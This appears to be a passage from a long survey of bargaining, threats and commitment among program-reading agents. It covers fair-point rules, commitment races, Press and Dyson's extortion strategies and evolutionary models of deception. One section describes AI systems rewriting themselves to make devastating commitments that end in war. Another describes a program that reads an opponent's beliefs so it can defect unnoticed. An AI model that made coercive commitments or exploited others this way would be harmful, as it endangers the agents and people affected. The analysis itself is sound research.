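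Another participant in that discussion replied that the exact probability does not matter if the opponent foresees the policy perfectly, because the opponent then never defects. If its foresight is imperfect, a probability just under the limit may be too high. For example, if the opponent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent always gives way, the agent must give way less than about 63 percent of the time to deter it (own calculation).

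Fighting can also do far more damage than it does in that game. The post on ultimatums considers a version of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, both get 0. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2, which the post treats as fair. Against a driver committed to going straight, the post recommends swerving 97 percent of the time, so that the committed driver averages 1.85, less than the fair 2.

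The post compares this policy with never swerving, which ends in a crash every time. The responder averages −3.97 under the policy, compared with −1 from always swerving. If a deterred driver agrees to the coin toss, the policy does better than always swerving only if fewer than about half of the committed drivers are impossible to deter (own calculations). The case for graded refusal is much stronger in the running dilemma, because a refusal leaves Row with 1 at worst.

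If the responder knows nothing about the other side's payoffs, the post recommends always refusing threats. With partial knowledge, the responder should give in with a probability low enough to be confident that the other side doesn't gain by threatening. Both policies carry a serious risk when a refusal can cause a crash.

### Leaving out the penalty

Both of Yudkowsky's methods waste some of the gains from cooperation. In the comments on his post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a method that wastes less. Each player names the outcome on the Pareto frontier that it thinks is fair, and each receives what the *other* player thinks it should get. If one names (12, 12) and the other (11, 13), the result is (11, 12). With 80 percent acceptance, the result was (10.4, 12).

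In the running dilemma, suppose Row thinks 3 each is fair and Column thinks it fair to rig at 0.75, which would give Row 2.25 and Column 3.5. Under Armstrong's rule, Row gets 2.25 and Column 3, whereas graded refusal would leave Row with only 2. Armstrong's outcome can be produced by a shared lottery in which both cooperate 70 percent of the time, both defect 15 percent, and Row cooperates alone the other 15 percent (own calculations).

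Under this rule, Column's payoff depends only on what Row thinks is fair, so Column can't gain by rigging. But it also loses nothing by treating Row badly. It could announce that 1.02 is a fair payoff for Row and still get 3.

A commenter argued that this makes the scheme fragile. When an agent gets the same payoff either way, its choice is arbitrary, so it would be prudent to expect the worst. The commenter called agents "pirates" if they maximise their own payoff and break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other player. Some agents may even get a little satisfaction from another's loss. A tiny penalty for unfairness is enough to restrain the pirates, but Armstrong's rule has none. Column could also threaten to lower its idea of Row's fair share unless it gets something in return.

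Armstrong himself pointed out that blackmail was possible if the players went on to negotiate improvements. One reply was that every scheme has this weakness. Even if a randomly chosen player dictates the outcome, the players can offer to choose a kinder outcome if picked, in exchange for concessions.

Other commenters regarded the two proposals as versions of one scheme. Each player sets a schedule of how much it will let the other have for every payoff it might get itself. Yudkowsky requires this amount to fall whenever the player's own payoff falls, and Armstrong's rule is the limiting case in which the amount stays constant. A steeper schedule gives the other side a stronger reason to accept the player's idea of fairness, but it wastes more if the two sides honestly disagree. One commenter worked out that when both players use such schedules, each does better with a flatter one, so the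 outcome approaches that of Armstrong's rule.

The critic of Armstrong's rule agreed that penalties could shrink towards zero between agents that fully understood and trusted each other's programs, and called punishment the "training wheels" of such cooperation. Yudkowsky wanted a steeper penalty schedule because some responders in a population may accept worse deals, and the penalty must outweigh what a player could gain by exploiting them.

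One commenter suggested giving the wasted value to a third party. In the example above, Column could get 3.5 while Row gets 2.25, so half a point is left over, and a third agent could take it if payoffs can be transferred. That would put the outcome back on the Pareto frontier, but the third agent would profit from disagreements and might bribe one of the others to disagree. The commenter proposed reducing the payouts slightly or adding more agents to make bribery harder, but accepted that the idea fails if everyone has to be part of the same deal.

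### Garrabrant's fair sets

Garrabrant turned Yudkowsky's idea into a general bargaining procedure in *Cooperative Oracles*. The work grew out of an attempt to improve on NicerBot, which is slightly exploitable. Each player has a *fair set*, which contains all the outcomes in which it does not regard itself as exploited. These may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure chooses an outcome that is in every player's fair set and that no other such outcome improves on for everyone.

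A player's fair set must include some response to whatever the others do, and the acceptable responses must not change abruptly as the others' choices change. "I must always get 5" fails the first condition, because Row can't get 5 when Column defects. Under these conditions, Garrabrant uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, to show that the fair sets always overlap. However, the overlap may contain nothing better than mutual defection.

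In his first example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each object only if the other gets more. Their fair sets overlap in the outcomes where they cooperate with equal probability, and the best of these is full cooperation. If one of them meets a hard-coded rigger that cooperates *q* times as often as it does, the only overlap is mutual defection (own calculation), so a fair set this strict amounts to flat refusal.

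In the second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90 percent of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore claims a payoff of 1.1 for itself and allows the other 0.8. These figures fit a dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. To discourage the other from holding out, each player lowers the other's allowance by 0.1 for every point by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each the same payoff *u*, where

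*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*).

So *u* is 23/30, or about 0.77. When both players cooperate equally often in this game, each player's payoff equals the probability of cooperation, so both cooperate about 77 percent of the time. Each would have received 1 under full cooperation and 0.8 under Armstrong's rule (own calculations).

With the payoffs in the running example, two players who each claim the right to rig at 0.9 and use the same penalty would cooperate about 72 percent of the time and get 2.64 each (own calculation). Fair sets let players with incompatible claims keep most of the gains from cooperation, whereas two Masquerade agents that tried to rig each other got only 1 each.

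The third example pairs a player from the first example with CooperateBot, which considers any outcome fair if it has cooperated. Both players therefore accept every outcome in which CooperateBot cooperates. These outcomes all lie on the Pareto frontier, so the result depends entirely on how the procedure chooses among them. Both players cooperate if the procedure picks the outcome best for CooperateBot, but if it picks the one best for the other player, that player exploits CooperateBot.

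### Where the fair point comes from

All these methods require someone to supply a fair point first. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution that identified it, and hoped that knowing how to use such a solution would help find one.

Equal payoffs are an unreliable test of fairness because they depend on the scale used for each player. A player's payoffs represent its preferences, and multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves those preferences unchanged. Doubling all of Column's payoffs in the running dilemma, for example, changes nothing about the players' choices, but mutual cooperation then gives Row 3 and Column 6. To equalise the payoffs, Column would have to cooperate fully while Row cooperated only 62.5 percent of the time (own calculation). A rule of equal payoffs would therefore make Row a rigger because of a change of units.

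Some rules don't depend on the units. John Nash's bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal. Gauthier's rule, as Koons describes it, compares each player's gain with the most that player could reasonably claim, and maximises the smallest of these relative gains. In the running dilemma, both rules give each player 3 if mutual defection is the starting point (own calculation). Any rule that treats the players alike will do the same, because the game is symmetric.

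The rules give different answers in less symmetric games. Suppose each player can keep 1 point or give it up to benefit the other. Row's gift is worth 2 to Column, and Column's gift is worth 4 to Row. If both keep their points, each gets 1. If both give, Row gets 4 and Column gets 2. Under Nash's rule, both should always give. Under Gauthier's rule, with no deal as the starting point, Row should always give and Column should give only five times in six, which brings Row 3.33 and Column 2.17 on average (own calculations).

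A Column that follows Gauthier looks like a rigger with *q* = 5/6 to a Row that follows Nash. If Row uses graded refusal, it accepts with a probability just under 6/7, so Row averages just under 3 and Column just under 2 (own calculations). Both do worse than under Gauthier's rule, even though neither has tried to exploit the other.

The starting point is also open to dispute. If it depends on how well each player would do in a fight, players gain by becoming more dangerous. Gauthier wanted to start from a state without coercion. Koons argues for a hypothetical state that includes conflict but leaves out everything people have invested in attack and defence. Preparing for conflict would then give no bargaining advantage, though natural strength still would.

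The *ROSE value*, a proposal from the same online community as Yudkowsky's post, tries to make fair points resistant to threats. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction", and the method assumes that players can pay each other. In the running dilemma it works like this (own calculations):

1. A coin toss decides who leads. Suppose it is Row.
2. Row chooses a move, then pays Column just enough to give the reply with the highest combined payoff. If Row defects, Column can get 1 by defecting too. Row pays Column 1 to cooperate instead and keeps 4 of its 5 points.
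3. Column proposes full cooperation, which brings a total of 6. Row gets the 4 it could have had anyway, and Column keeps the other 2.
4. Averaging over both results of the coin toss gives each player 3.

Now suppose Column acquires a button that destroys 3 of Row's points without losing any of its own. The *coco value*, an older method, starts from a fight in which each player tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. With the button, it gives Row 1.5 and Column 4.5 instead of 3 each. The ROSE value stays at 3 each, because pressing the button lowers what Row could get alone by as much as it lowers the total, so Column has no additional surplus to extract (own calculations).

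The proposal's inventor proved that, when one player can do nothing but pay, the proposed division is the only one with certain desirable properties. He was less sure about the general case, and thought that some conditional threats might still work there. If players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE points, and the players must then bargain over which one to use.

Koons describes the choice between ideas of fairness as a coordination problem. In his example, two players get 3 and 2 if both adopt one idea, 2 and 3 if both adopt the other, and nothing if they differ. This is the same kind of game as the choice between boxing and ballet, which superrational players couldn't solve. Koons expects people to settle on an idea that stands out, often because it is already customary, even if it is arbitrary. A custom that gave one group the right to rig could therefore be stable,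 as long as both groups thought it was fair.

Players without a shared custom could revise their ideas of fairness when others keep refusing their offers. That would reduce the losses from honest disagreement, but an opponent could then use refusals to push a player towards worse terms. A defender of graded refusal replied that a player should never revise its idea of fairness towards anything asymmetric. That advice works in the running dilemma, but not in the game of unequal gifts, where the players aren't in symmetric positions.

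## The race to commit first

A policy of refusing rigged offers, always or some of the time, deters a rigger only if the rigger learns of the policy before fixing its terms. If the rigger fixes its terms first, Row can only accept them or lose by refusing. Each player therefore has a reason to settle its own policy before the other's policy can influence it.

### From acceptors to early binders

The contest starts with a responder that accepts any deal better than mutual defection. By accepting, it gains 3*q* − 1 more than it would by refusing, and it only needs to know how Column will respond to each of its moves.

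Such a responder gives other agents a reason to rig their strategies. A rigger gains 2(1 − *q*) points more from each acceptor than it would from honest cooperation, or 1 point more at *q* = 0.5. The rigger has to know that Row accepts terms like these, and Row has to be able to read them, because otherwise they give Row no reason to cooperate.

When Column is a rigger, Row can gain by refusing its offer. A strategic rigger that foresees the refusal switches to full cooperation, which gives Row 3(1 − *q*) more points than accepting would, or 1.5 more at *q* = 0.5. But the rigger now has to be able to predict Row's choice. If Column can't foresee the refusal, its offer stays the same and Row loses 3*q* − 1 points.

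Column can exploit this by fixing its terms before working out what Row will do, so that nothing about Row's policy can affect them. If Row hasn't decided to refuse, it does better by accepting the fixed offer of 0.5. If Row has already decided to refuse, both get 1. Committing early helps Column only against a responder that is still undecided when it learns of the commitment, and Column can't find out which kind it faces without giving up the advantage of committing first.

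The philosopher Derek Parfit described much of this sequence in 1984. If everyone can see everyone else's dispositions, and nobody knowingly does what is worse for themselves, a person gains by becoming a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats. Others can protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", whom a threat-fulfiller gains nothing by threatening. In Parfit's example, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave ends this by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer, which works only because the master had not already threatened to ignore any such change. Later the master forgets that the slave has changed and repeats the threat to get a coconut. The slave refuses, and the master blows them both up. Parfit concluded that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it.

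### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo (2019) named the contest in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He wrote about "consequentialists", which he defined narrowly as agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats, even those made because they were expected to give in, unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

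"First" here refers to the order in which an agent learns about others' commitments, not to clock time. Each agent makes decisions while still learning about the others in its own order, and a consequentialist gives way to whatever commitments it has discovered so far. A program written today can therefore be first relative to one written ten years ago, if the older program studies the newer one before settling on a policy.

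The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that think briefly about game theory, then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other sets the threshold at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. They meet many years later and end up at war, although both commitments were meant for defence.

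A small disagreement is enough to cause this. In the game of unequal gifts, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution agrees with Gauthier's rule and gives Column slightly more than Nash's solution does. If each player refuses any deal that gives the other more than its own rule allows, they get 1 each (own calculations).

Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, that others would find such commitments easier to believe, and that some AI systems might have less to fear from retaliation. People also fight more when there is no authority over them. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and he wasn't certain that the problem was big.

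### Yudkowsky's reply and Dai's doubt

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He answers an excessive demand with graded refusal. This policy doesn't depend on when the demand was made, so committing earlier doesn't help the other side.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed, but pointed out that an agent that reasons like this isn't a consequentialist in his narrow sense. He worried about the agents people would build. Under the standard accounts of rationality, an agent should choose the best response to what others do, and an AI system that followed one of these accounts might get caught in a race before it learned to reason differently.

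Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution existed even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and everyone working on it seemed to get stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to build that reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the answer might instead be for everyone to try to win the race as cleverly as possible, or to combine racing with trading. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he didn't know how to solve, and had meant to describe some properties a solution would need.

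Other participants objected that graded refusal influences only opponents that adapt to it, and that an opponent can try to make the responder adapt instead. In the running dilemma, Column could penalise Row in turn for its idea of fairness, by offering 0.5 only to responders whose policy is always to accept it and defecting against all others. A Row that uses graded refusal then gets 1, compared with 1.33 against an ordinary rigger, and could get 1.5 by giving up its policy (own calculations).

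Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to give in to an opponent that tried to win by being one level more sophisticated, and that the opponent would be the one to suffer. A critic replied that the agent who refuses suffers too, and asked why most superintelligent agents should share Yudkowsky's idea of a reasonable policy. An agent that expected most others to adapt to it would have reason to be stubborn. The objection is strongest in games such as the one with unequal gifts, where several outcomes could plausibly be considered fair. In the running dilemma, full cooperation is an obvious outcome to agree on, but even there two players may commit before either knows what the other considers fair.

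There are two proposals for slowing the race. Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found good bargaining policies, because it can't give way to commitments it hasn't discovered. A later forum post proposed a compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. After the announcements, each player confirms or withdraws its commitment depending on what the others decide. This method works only among players that adopt it, and its author accepted that it would start new races.

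### Moving logically first

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human can't simulate the agent, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. She therefore writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

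The human moves *logically first*, whichever of them writes first. Dai suggested in 2009 that this order depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B moves first, because B can treat A's choice as depending on B's, while A has to take B's choice as given.

The human still needs to know that the agent will predict her number and choose the best reply to it, but the prediction doesn't have to be perfect. In a smaller version of the game, the two numbers may add up to at most 3, and the player who moves first chooses between 1 and 2. If the other player never writes more than 2, writing 1 always earns 1. Writing 2 earns 2 if the other player predicts it and nothing otherwise, so it does better on average when predictions are right more than half the time. In the original game, writing 9 is better than an even split if the other player gives way more than five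 times in nine (own calculation).

Readers pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, because if one player is sure to take the large share, the other does best to take the small one. In the dilemma, announcing that you will defect gains nothing, because the other player's best reply is to defect too. A rigged strategy makes moving first profitable even in the dilemma. Column can fix *q* at 0.34 knowing only that Row will accept any deal better than 1. Even if Row is far better at prediction and understands exactly what Column has done, it still cooperates for barely more than it would get by refusing. Column's program only has to verify that Row cooperates, which may be much easier than working out how Row would respond to every possible offer.

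Moving second can be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict the other always wins, and a general benefits from knowing the enemy's plan. When a buyer and a seller are both unsure what something is worth, each may prefer the other to name a price first. Moving first helps when the other player's best reply to a commitment is the one the committed player wants.

Dai thought at first that the better predictor could always use less of its computing power. But the other player would have to believe it had done so, which is hard if that player can't follow the better predictor's reasoning. If the two players think alike, they might also both decide to predict less, and neither would gain an advantage. Yudkowsky found it odd that agents would compete to be stupider. He argued that since both players want to move logically first, neither will. In his view, an agent should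 respond only to the kinds of offers it wants to encourage. This rules out rewarding threats, but it doesn't settle who moves first.

### When knowledge hurts

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested wearing a blindfold as a simple defence in Chicken. If one driver can't see whether the other has thrown out the steering wheel, the other has no reason to throw it out. Where players influence each other only through prediction, either can get the same protection by not simulating the other.

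In the running dilemma, a complete blindfold doesn't help Row, because Row also needs to see that Column will cooperate in return. If Row cooperates without being able to read *q*, Column does best by setting *q* to zero and getting 5. Row expects this and defects, and both get 1.

Row does much better if it can read only part of Column's program. Suppose Row can verify whether Column is certain to return cooperation, but can't tell a *q* of 0.99 from a *q* of 0. If Column doesn't offer certainty, it has no reason to offer any cooperation, so Row expects it to defect and defects too. Row doesn't have to commit to this in advance, because defecting is its best reply to expected defection. Column foresees this and offers full cooperation, so both get 3. If Row can then read the exact odds, and Column knows that Row accepts any *q* above 1/3, Column lowers *q* to 0.34 and Row's payoff falls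 from 3 to 1.02 (own calculations).

The loss depends on Column knowing what Row can read. If Row secretly learned to read the odds, Column would keep offering full cooperation. Against a hard-coded 0.99 rigger, the extra information raises Row's payoff by 1.97, because Row can accept an offer it would otherwise have refused.

This case tests Yudkowsky's claim that a TDT agent never regrets being given information. The argument is that an agent that knows more can always follow the policy it would have followed knowing less. Row could read the exact odds and still refuse anything short of certainty. If Column foresaw this, Row would get 3 again. But once Row has read an offer of 0.34, it would get 1 instead of 1.02 by refusing, so an agent that considers only what can still happen will accept.

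The same thing happens in Dai's coin toss. A TDT agent that has seen heads doesn't pay, so it would do better on average if nobody told it how the coin had landed. The claim therefore fails for a TDT agent that learns the offer before deciding how to respond. It holds better for an updateless agent, which can stick to a refusal.

Even an updateless agent can suffer from what others believe it knows. The human in the number game hasn't examined the agent's policy and relies on the agent's reputation as a predictor. If the agent's policy is to write 5 no matter what it predicts, she still writes 9, and neither gets anything.

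### How many acceptors a rigger needs

Suppose a rigger meets many responders and can't tell which accept any rig and which refuse. Rigging beats honest cooperation if the share of acceptors is above 1/(2 − *q*), the same limit that graded refusal sets on a single responder's acceptance rate. The greediest rig needs only about 60 percent of responders to accept, while a rig of *q* = 0.99 needs about 99 percent. So a rigger that expects some refusals, but thinks acceptors will take anything, has no reason to be moderate.

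In a population, these shares can change as more successful types leave more descendants or attract more imitators. Suppose the population contains only acceptors and riggers, who pair up at random, and two riggers who meet get 1 each. The shares settle when acceptors make up (3*q* − 1)/(1 + *q*) of the population. At *q* = 0.99, riggers are about 1 percent of the population and the average payoff is very close to 3. At *q* = 0.5, they are two-thirds and the average is 2. At *q* = 0.4, they are 86 percent and the average is 1.46 (own calculations).

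Adding refusers doesn't help if the riggers make everyone the same offer. A refuser gets 3*q* − 1 less than an acceptor from each meeting with a rigger, and the same as an acceptor from everyone else, so refusers die out first. The race moves from riggers to refusers only if riggers can recognise refusers and offer them full cooperation. A refuser then gets 3 from a rigger while an acceptor gets 3*q*, so refusers spread and the riggers gradually run out of acceptors.

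### A paradox with three players

A puzzle posted on LessWrong in 2011 shows how agents that accept good deals can support the agents that exploit them. An organiser repeatedly picks three agents at random, shows each agent the other two's code and asks each to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other two agents 3 children and the cooperator none. Defecting gives the defector 2 children and the others none. Children inherit their parent's decision theory, and each agent cares only about how many children it has.

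A TDT agent defects when both other players are DefectBots. It cooperates when at least one other player is a TDT agent, because that agent will do the same and 3 children are better than 2. In a group of two TDT agents and one DefectBot, each TDT agent therefore gets 3 children. The DefectBot gets 8, which is more than the 6 that each agent gets in a group of three TDT agents.

If a large population starts with equal numbers of TDT agents and DefectBots, the two types grow at the same rate. From any other starting mixture, the ratio moves towards one to one. An agent picked from the even mixture has 3.5 children on average, compared with 6 in a population of TDT agents alone (own calculation). If the payoffs are changed so that defecting brings 200 children and cooperating gives 201 to each of the others, DefectBots end up outnumbering TDT agents by 100 to 1.

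The puzzle also includes CliqueBots, which cooperate only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. When all three types are present, CliqueBots take over the population whatever the starting proportions. They give up the 3 children they could get by cooperating when grouped with another CliqueBot and a DefectBot, but this means DefectBots never benefit from their cooperation.

The puzzle's own solution was that its TDT agents were short-sighted. If they cared about distant descendants, they would refuse to help DefectBots, because driving the DefectBots out would bring much faster growth later. Some readers denied that the agents had lost, because they had maximised their number of children, and their goal was never to maximise their share of the population. Another reader pointed out, and the puzzle's author agreed, that an agent's policy also affects which opponents it is likely to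 meet, so even an agent that cares only about its own children can't treat each game separately.

No strategy can win in every population. One reader showed this with an example of two kinds of CliqueBot, each of which cooperates only with its own kind, so a newcomer can't beat both.

### Defectors nobody can identify

TDT agents in the three-player puzzle can see who the defectors are. In a related problem, which grew out of the 2009 exchange about CDT programs, a few CDT agents are mixed in with TDT agents, and the agents can't tell which are which. One version has two parallel worlds full of TDT agents. In one world a TDT child is born, and in the other a mutation produces a CDT child who looks like everyone else. Both children play many one-shot dilemmas with their neighbours, and the CDT child has the happier life.

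Suppose a share *c* of agents use CDT and the rest use TDT. With the running example's payoffs, TDT agents average 3(1 − *c*) if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so they cooperate as long as *c* is below two-thirds. While they cooperate, CDT agents average 5 − 4*c*. If one agent in ten uses CDT, the CDT agents average 4.6 and the TDT agents 2.7. The CDT agents stay ahead until their share reaches two-thirds, when the TDT agents stop cooperating and everyone gets 1 (own calculations).

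Yudkowsky suggested in 2009 that TDT agents might all defect if someone sent in a CDT program, which would give people a reason to send TDT programs instead. That could deter a designer who foresees the response, but not a mutation, which happens regardless of the consequences. In the example with one CDT agent in ten, the TDT agents would also lose 1.7 points per game by defecting. One reader thought defecting could still be worthwhile if the CDT agents would otherwise use their early lead to take over. In a single round with nothing after it, the same reader expected the TDT agents to cooperate and the CDT agents to score higher.

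### The Extortion War

*Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* tells a similar story as a folk tale about the number game. Agents meet at random, recognise each other's type and leave descendants in proportion to their payoffs. At first they are all CDT agents, who name 5 against each other. Then "9-bots" arrive, which always name 9. A CDT agent that meets one names 1, because that is the most it can get.

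If CDT agents make up a share *p* of the population, they average 4*p* + 1 and the 9-bots average 9*p*, since two 9-bots get nothing from each other. The shares settle when *p* is one-fifth, and everyone then averages 1.8.

One CDT agent, Funk-tunul, announces that she will name 9 whenever she meets another CDT agent. The others protest but name 1. She still names 1 against the 9-bots, so she averages 2.6, about 44 percent more than everyone else. If she had also named 9 against the 9-bots, she would have averaged 1.8, the same as a 9-bot (own calculations). Her descendants name 5 with each other and keep extorting the CDT agents. Once her descendants are numerous enough, they stop giving in to the 9-bots, and both the 9-bots and the CDT agents dwindle.

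The author admitted in a note that this last change of policy was hand-waving, because the model didn't produce it. A descendant loses 1 point by defying a 9-bot, so defiance never raises its payoff when meetings are random. A commenter found that defiance can still raise the descendants' share relative to the 9-bots, because each 9-bot loses 9 points when defied. If CDT agents make up a fifth of the population, this happens once Funk-tunul's descendants exceed about 7 percent (own calculation). As in the three-player puzzle, the best policy depends on whether agents want high payoffs or a large share of the population.

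Another reader objected that Funk-tunul wins because she announces her number first and the others believe her, not because she has a better decision theory, and that any CDT agent could have done the same. The objection fits the first half of the story, where she gains by moving first against agents that adapt. But it doesn't fully explain her descendants' refusal, since each of them has to turn down a point that a CDT agent in the same position would take.

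### Whether the race ends

All these agents know their opponent's type, or at least the proportions of each type. A forum example shows how an agent could exploit uncertainty. Suppose a responder thinks it faces either PrudentBot or DefectBot. With the running payoffs, it cooperates if it considers PrudentBot more than one-third likely (own calculation). A program that can read the responder's beliefs could wait until the responder is confident enough to cooperate, then defect. It could also escape suspicion because the responder had never considered that such a program might exist.

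*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models how such abilities might evolve. Each individual has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Greater sophistication carries a fitness penalty, but in some encounters it lets an individual deceive less sophisticated opponents about its preferences and intentions. In the other encounters, the two see each other's preferences correctly.

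They found that an outcome in which everyone plays one definite action is stable essentially only if it is an efficient Nash equilibrium, and that when it is stable, everyone has the same ability to deceive. In games with such an equilibrium, the contest to be more sophisticated can therefore end with nobody ahead.

The running dilemma doesn't have one, since its only equilibrium is mutual defection (own reasoning). Any stable state would have to be a mixture of behaviours. Heller and Mohlin also found stable mixtures in which individuals with different abilities to deceive coexist and play outcomes that aren't equilibria. In this model, evolution in the dilemma might reach a stable state where both the deceivers and the individuals they deceive survive. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to program games, where full cooperation can be an equilibrium.

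## Extortion in repeated games

In a single game, Column can profit from a rigged strategy only if Row can read or predict Column's program. In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, where the same two players meet repeatedly, Row can learn Column's terms from play alone. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, won the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and many writers took this as evidence that fair strategies do best.

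Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple strategy can force an opponent to accept an unfair share. For decades, most people who studied the game had assumed this was impossible.

### Four probabilities that fix the split

Their strategies use only the result of the previous round, so Column's strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result. In Press and Dyson's main example, Column cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection.

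A player's *surplus* is its payoff minus 1, the payoff each player gets from mutual defection. In a long game, Column's average surplus is exactly three times Row's, whatever Row does. This ratio, 3, is the *extortion factor*. The table shows where the four probabilities come from (own calculations).

| Last round | Column's surplus | Row's surplus | Column's surplus minus 3 × Row's | Chance that Column cooperates next |
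|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only Column cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Row cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column shows how far each round leaves Column ahead of or behind its target. Rounds in which Column cooperates leave it behind, and each point behind adds 1/26 to the chance that it switches to defection. Rounds in which Column defects leave it ahead or level, and each point ahead adds 1/26 to the chance that it switches back. Column can't switch to defection twice without switching back, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally common. The points ahead and behind therefore cancel out, so Column's total surplus is three times Row's. Row's choices change the size of the two surpluses but not their ratio.

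Press and Dyson proved this by choosing Column's probabilities so that a certain matrix determinant is zero, which is why they called the whole class *zero-determinant strategies*. Such a strategy enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Extortion is one kind, and another fixes Row's payoff. If Column uses the probabilities 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four results in the table, Row averages 2 whatever it does (own calculation). Column can hold Row to any average from 1 to 3 in this way, but it can't fix its own payoff.

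Against the extortioner in the table, Row does best by cooperating in every round. Column then cooperates 7/11 of the time, or about 64 percent, so Row averages 1.91 and Column 3.73. In the long run, this is a rigged mixed strategy with *q* = 7/11. An extortion factor of *χ* corresponds to

*q* = (*χ* + 4) / (3*χ* + 2).

A factor of 1 is full reciprocity, and tit for tat is one strategy that enforces it. Rigging at *q* = 0.99 corresponds to a factor of about 1.03, and rigging at *q* = 0.5 to a factor of 6. As the factor grows without limit, *q* falls towards 1/3, the same bound as in the one-shot game (own calculations).

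### What repetition adds

Row no longer has to read Column's program, because it can observe how Column plays. If Row keeps cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation, there is a 96 percent chance that Column will defect unprovoked within the next 20 rounds (own calculation). Estimating all four probabilities takes longer, because Row has to see how Column reacts to each result. Remembering more rounds doesn't help Row escape the extortion. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent that remembers only one round, a player with a longer memory gets the same average payoffs as it would with some strategy that also remembers only one round.

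Row can also refuse partially, by cooperating in only some rounds. A one-shot rigger defects against anything less than certain cooperation, but the extortioner rewards partial cooperation with a partial share. If Row cooperates in a random half of the rounds, Row averages 1.52 and Column 2.56. Each point Row gives up by withholding cooperation lowers Column's payoff by three. If Row cooperates in a random two-thirds of the rounds, Column averages 3, the same as from honest cooperation, and Row averages 1.67. Row would get the same payoff in the one-shot game from graded refusal of an offer of 7/11 (own calculations).

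Row can also refuse temporarily, so that it loses less in finding out whether Column will change its terms. Suppose Row defects for the first 50 rounds of a 500-round game, and a strategic extortioner responds by cooperating fully for the remaining 450. Row loses about 45 points if Column never gives way and gains about 445 if it does. The test is worth trying if Row thinks there is more than a 9 percent chance that Column is strategic. In the one-shot game, flatly refusing the same offer is worthwhile only if that chance is above 45 percent (own calculations). However, a strategic extortioner can defeat the test by waiting if it expects Row to stop after 50 rounds.

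### Adapting and having a theory of mind

Whether extortion succeeds depends on how Row thinks about Column. Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff and takes no account of Column's payoff or strategy. A player with a *theory of mind* thinks that Column also has a strategy and might change it in response to what Row does.

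Column can exploit the first kind of opponent without monitoring it further. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 against an opponent that improved its payoff in small steps. They tried ten versions that differed in how easily the opponent could change each part of its strategy. In all ten, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, and the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 while the opponent got 1.59. The same thing happened in a much larger number of other runs, though they didn't prove that it always does.

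The result depends partly on the payoffs. An opponent that starts by always defecting has to gain from its first small step towards cooperation. Press and Dyson's formula for that gain is positive only if the payoff for mutual defection is less than the average of the payoffs to a lone defector and its victim. In the running dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 and that average is 2.5, so the opponent has a reason to start cooperating. It would not have this reason if mutual defection gave each player 2.6.

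A player with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate in the hope that Column will lower its extortion factor. The repeated dilemma then becomes an ultimatum game, with Column as the proposer. Press and Dyson advised an extortioner facing such a player to watch for signs of refusal and lower the factor if necessary, perhaps to the fair value of 1.

Refusing to cooperate achieves nothing if Column has fixed its strategy and stopped monitoring the game. Row then does best to cooperate, just as it would with a hard-coded rigger. A theory of mind could even hurt Row if it led Row to keep bargaining with a program that nobody was monitoring.

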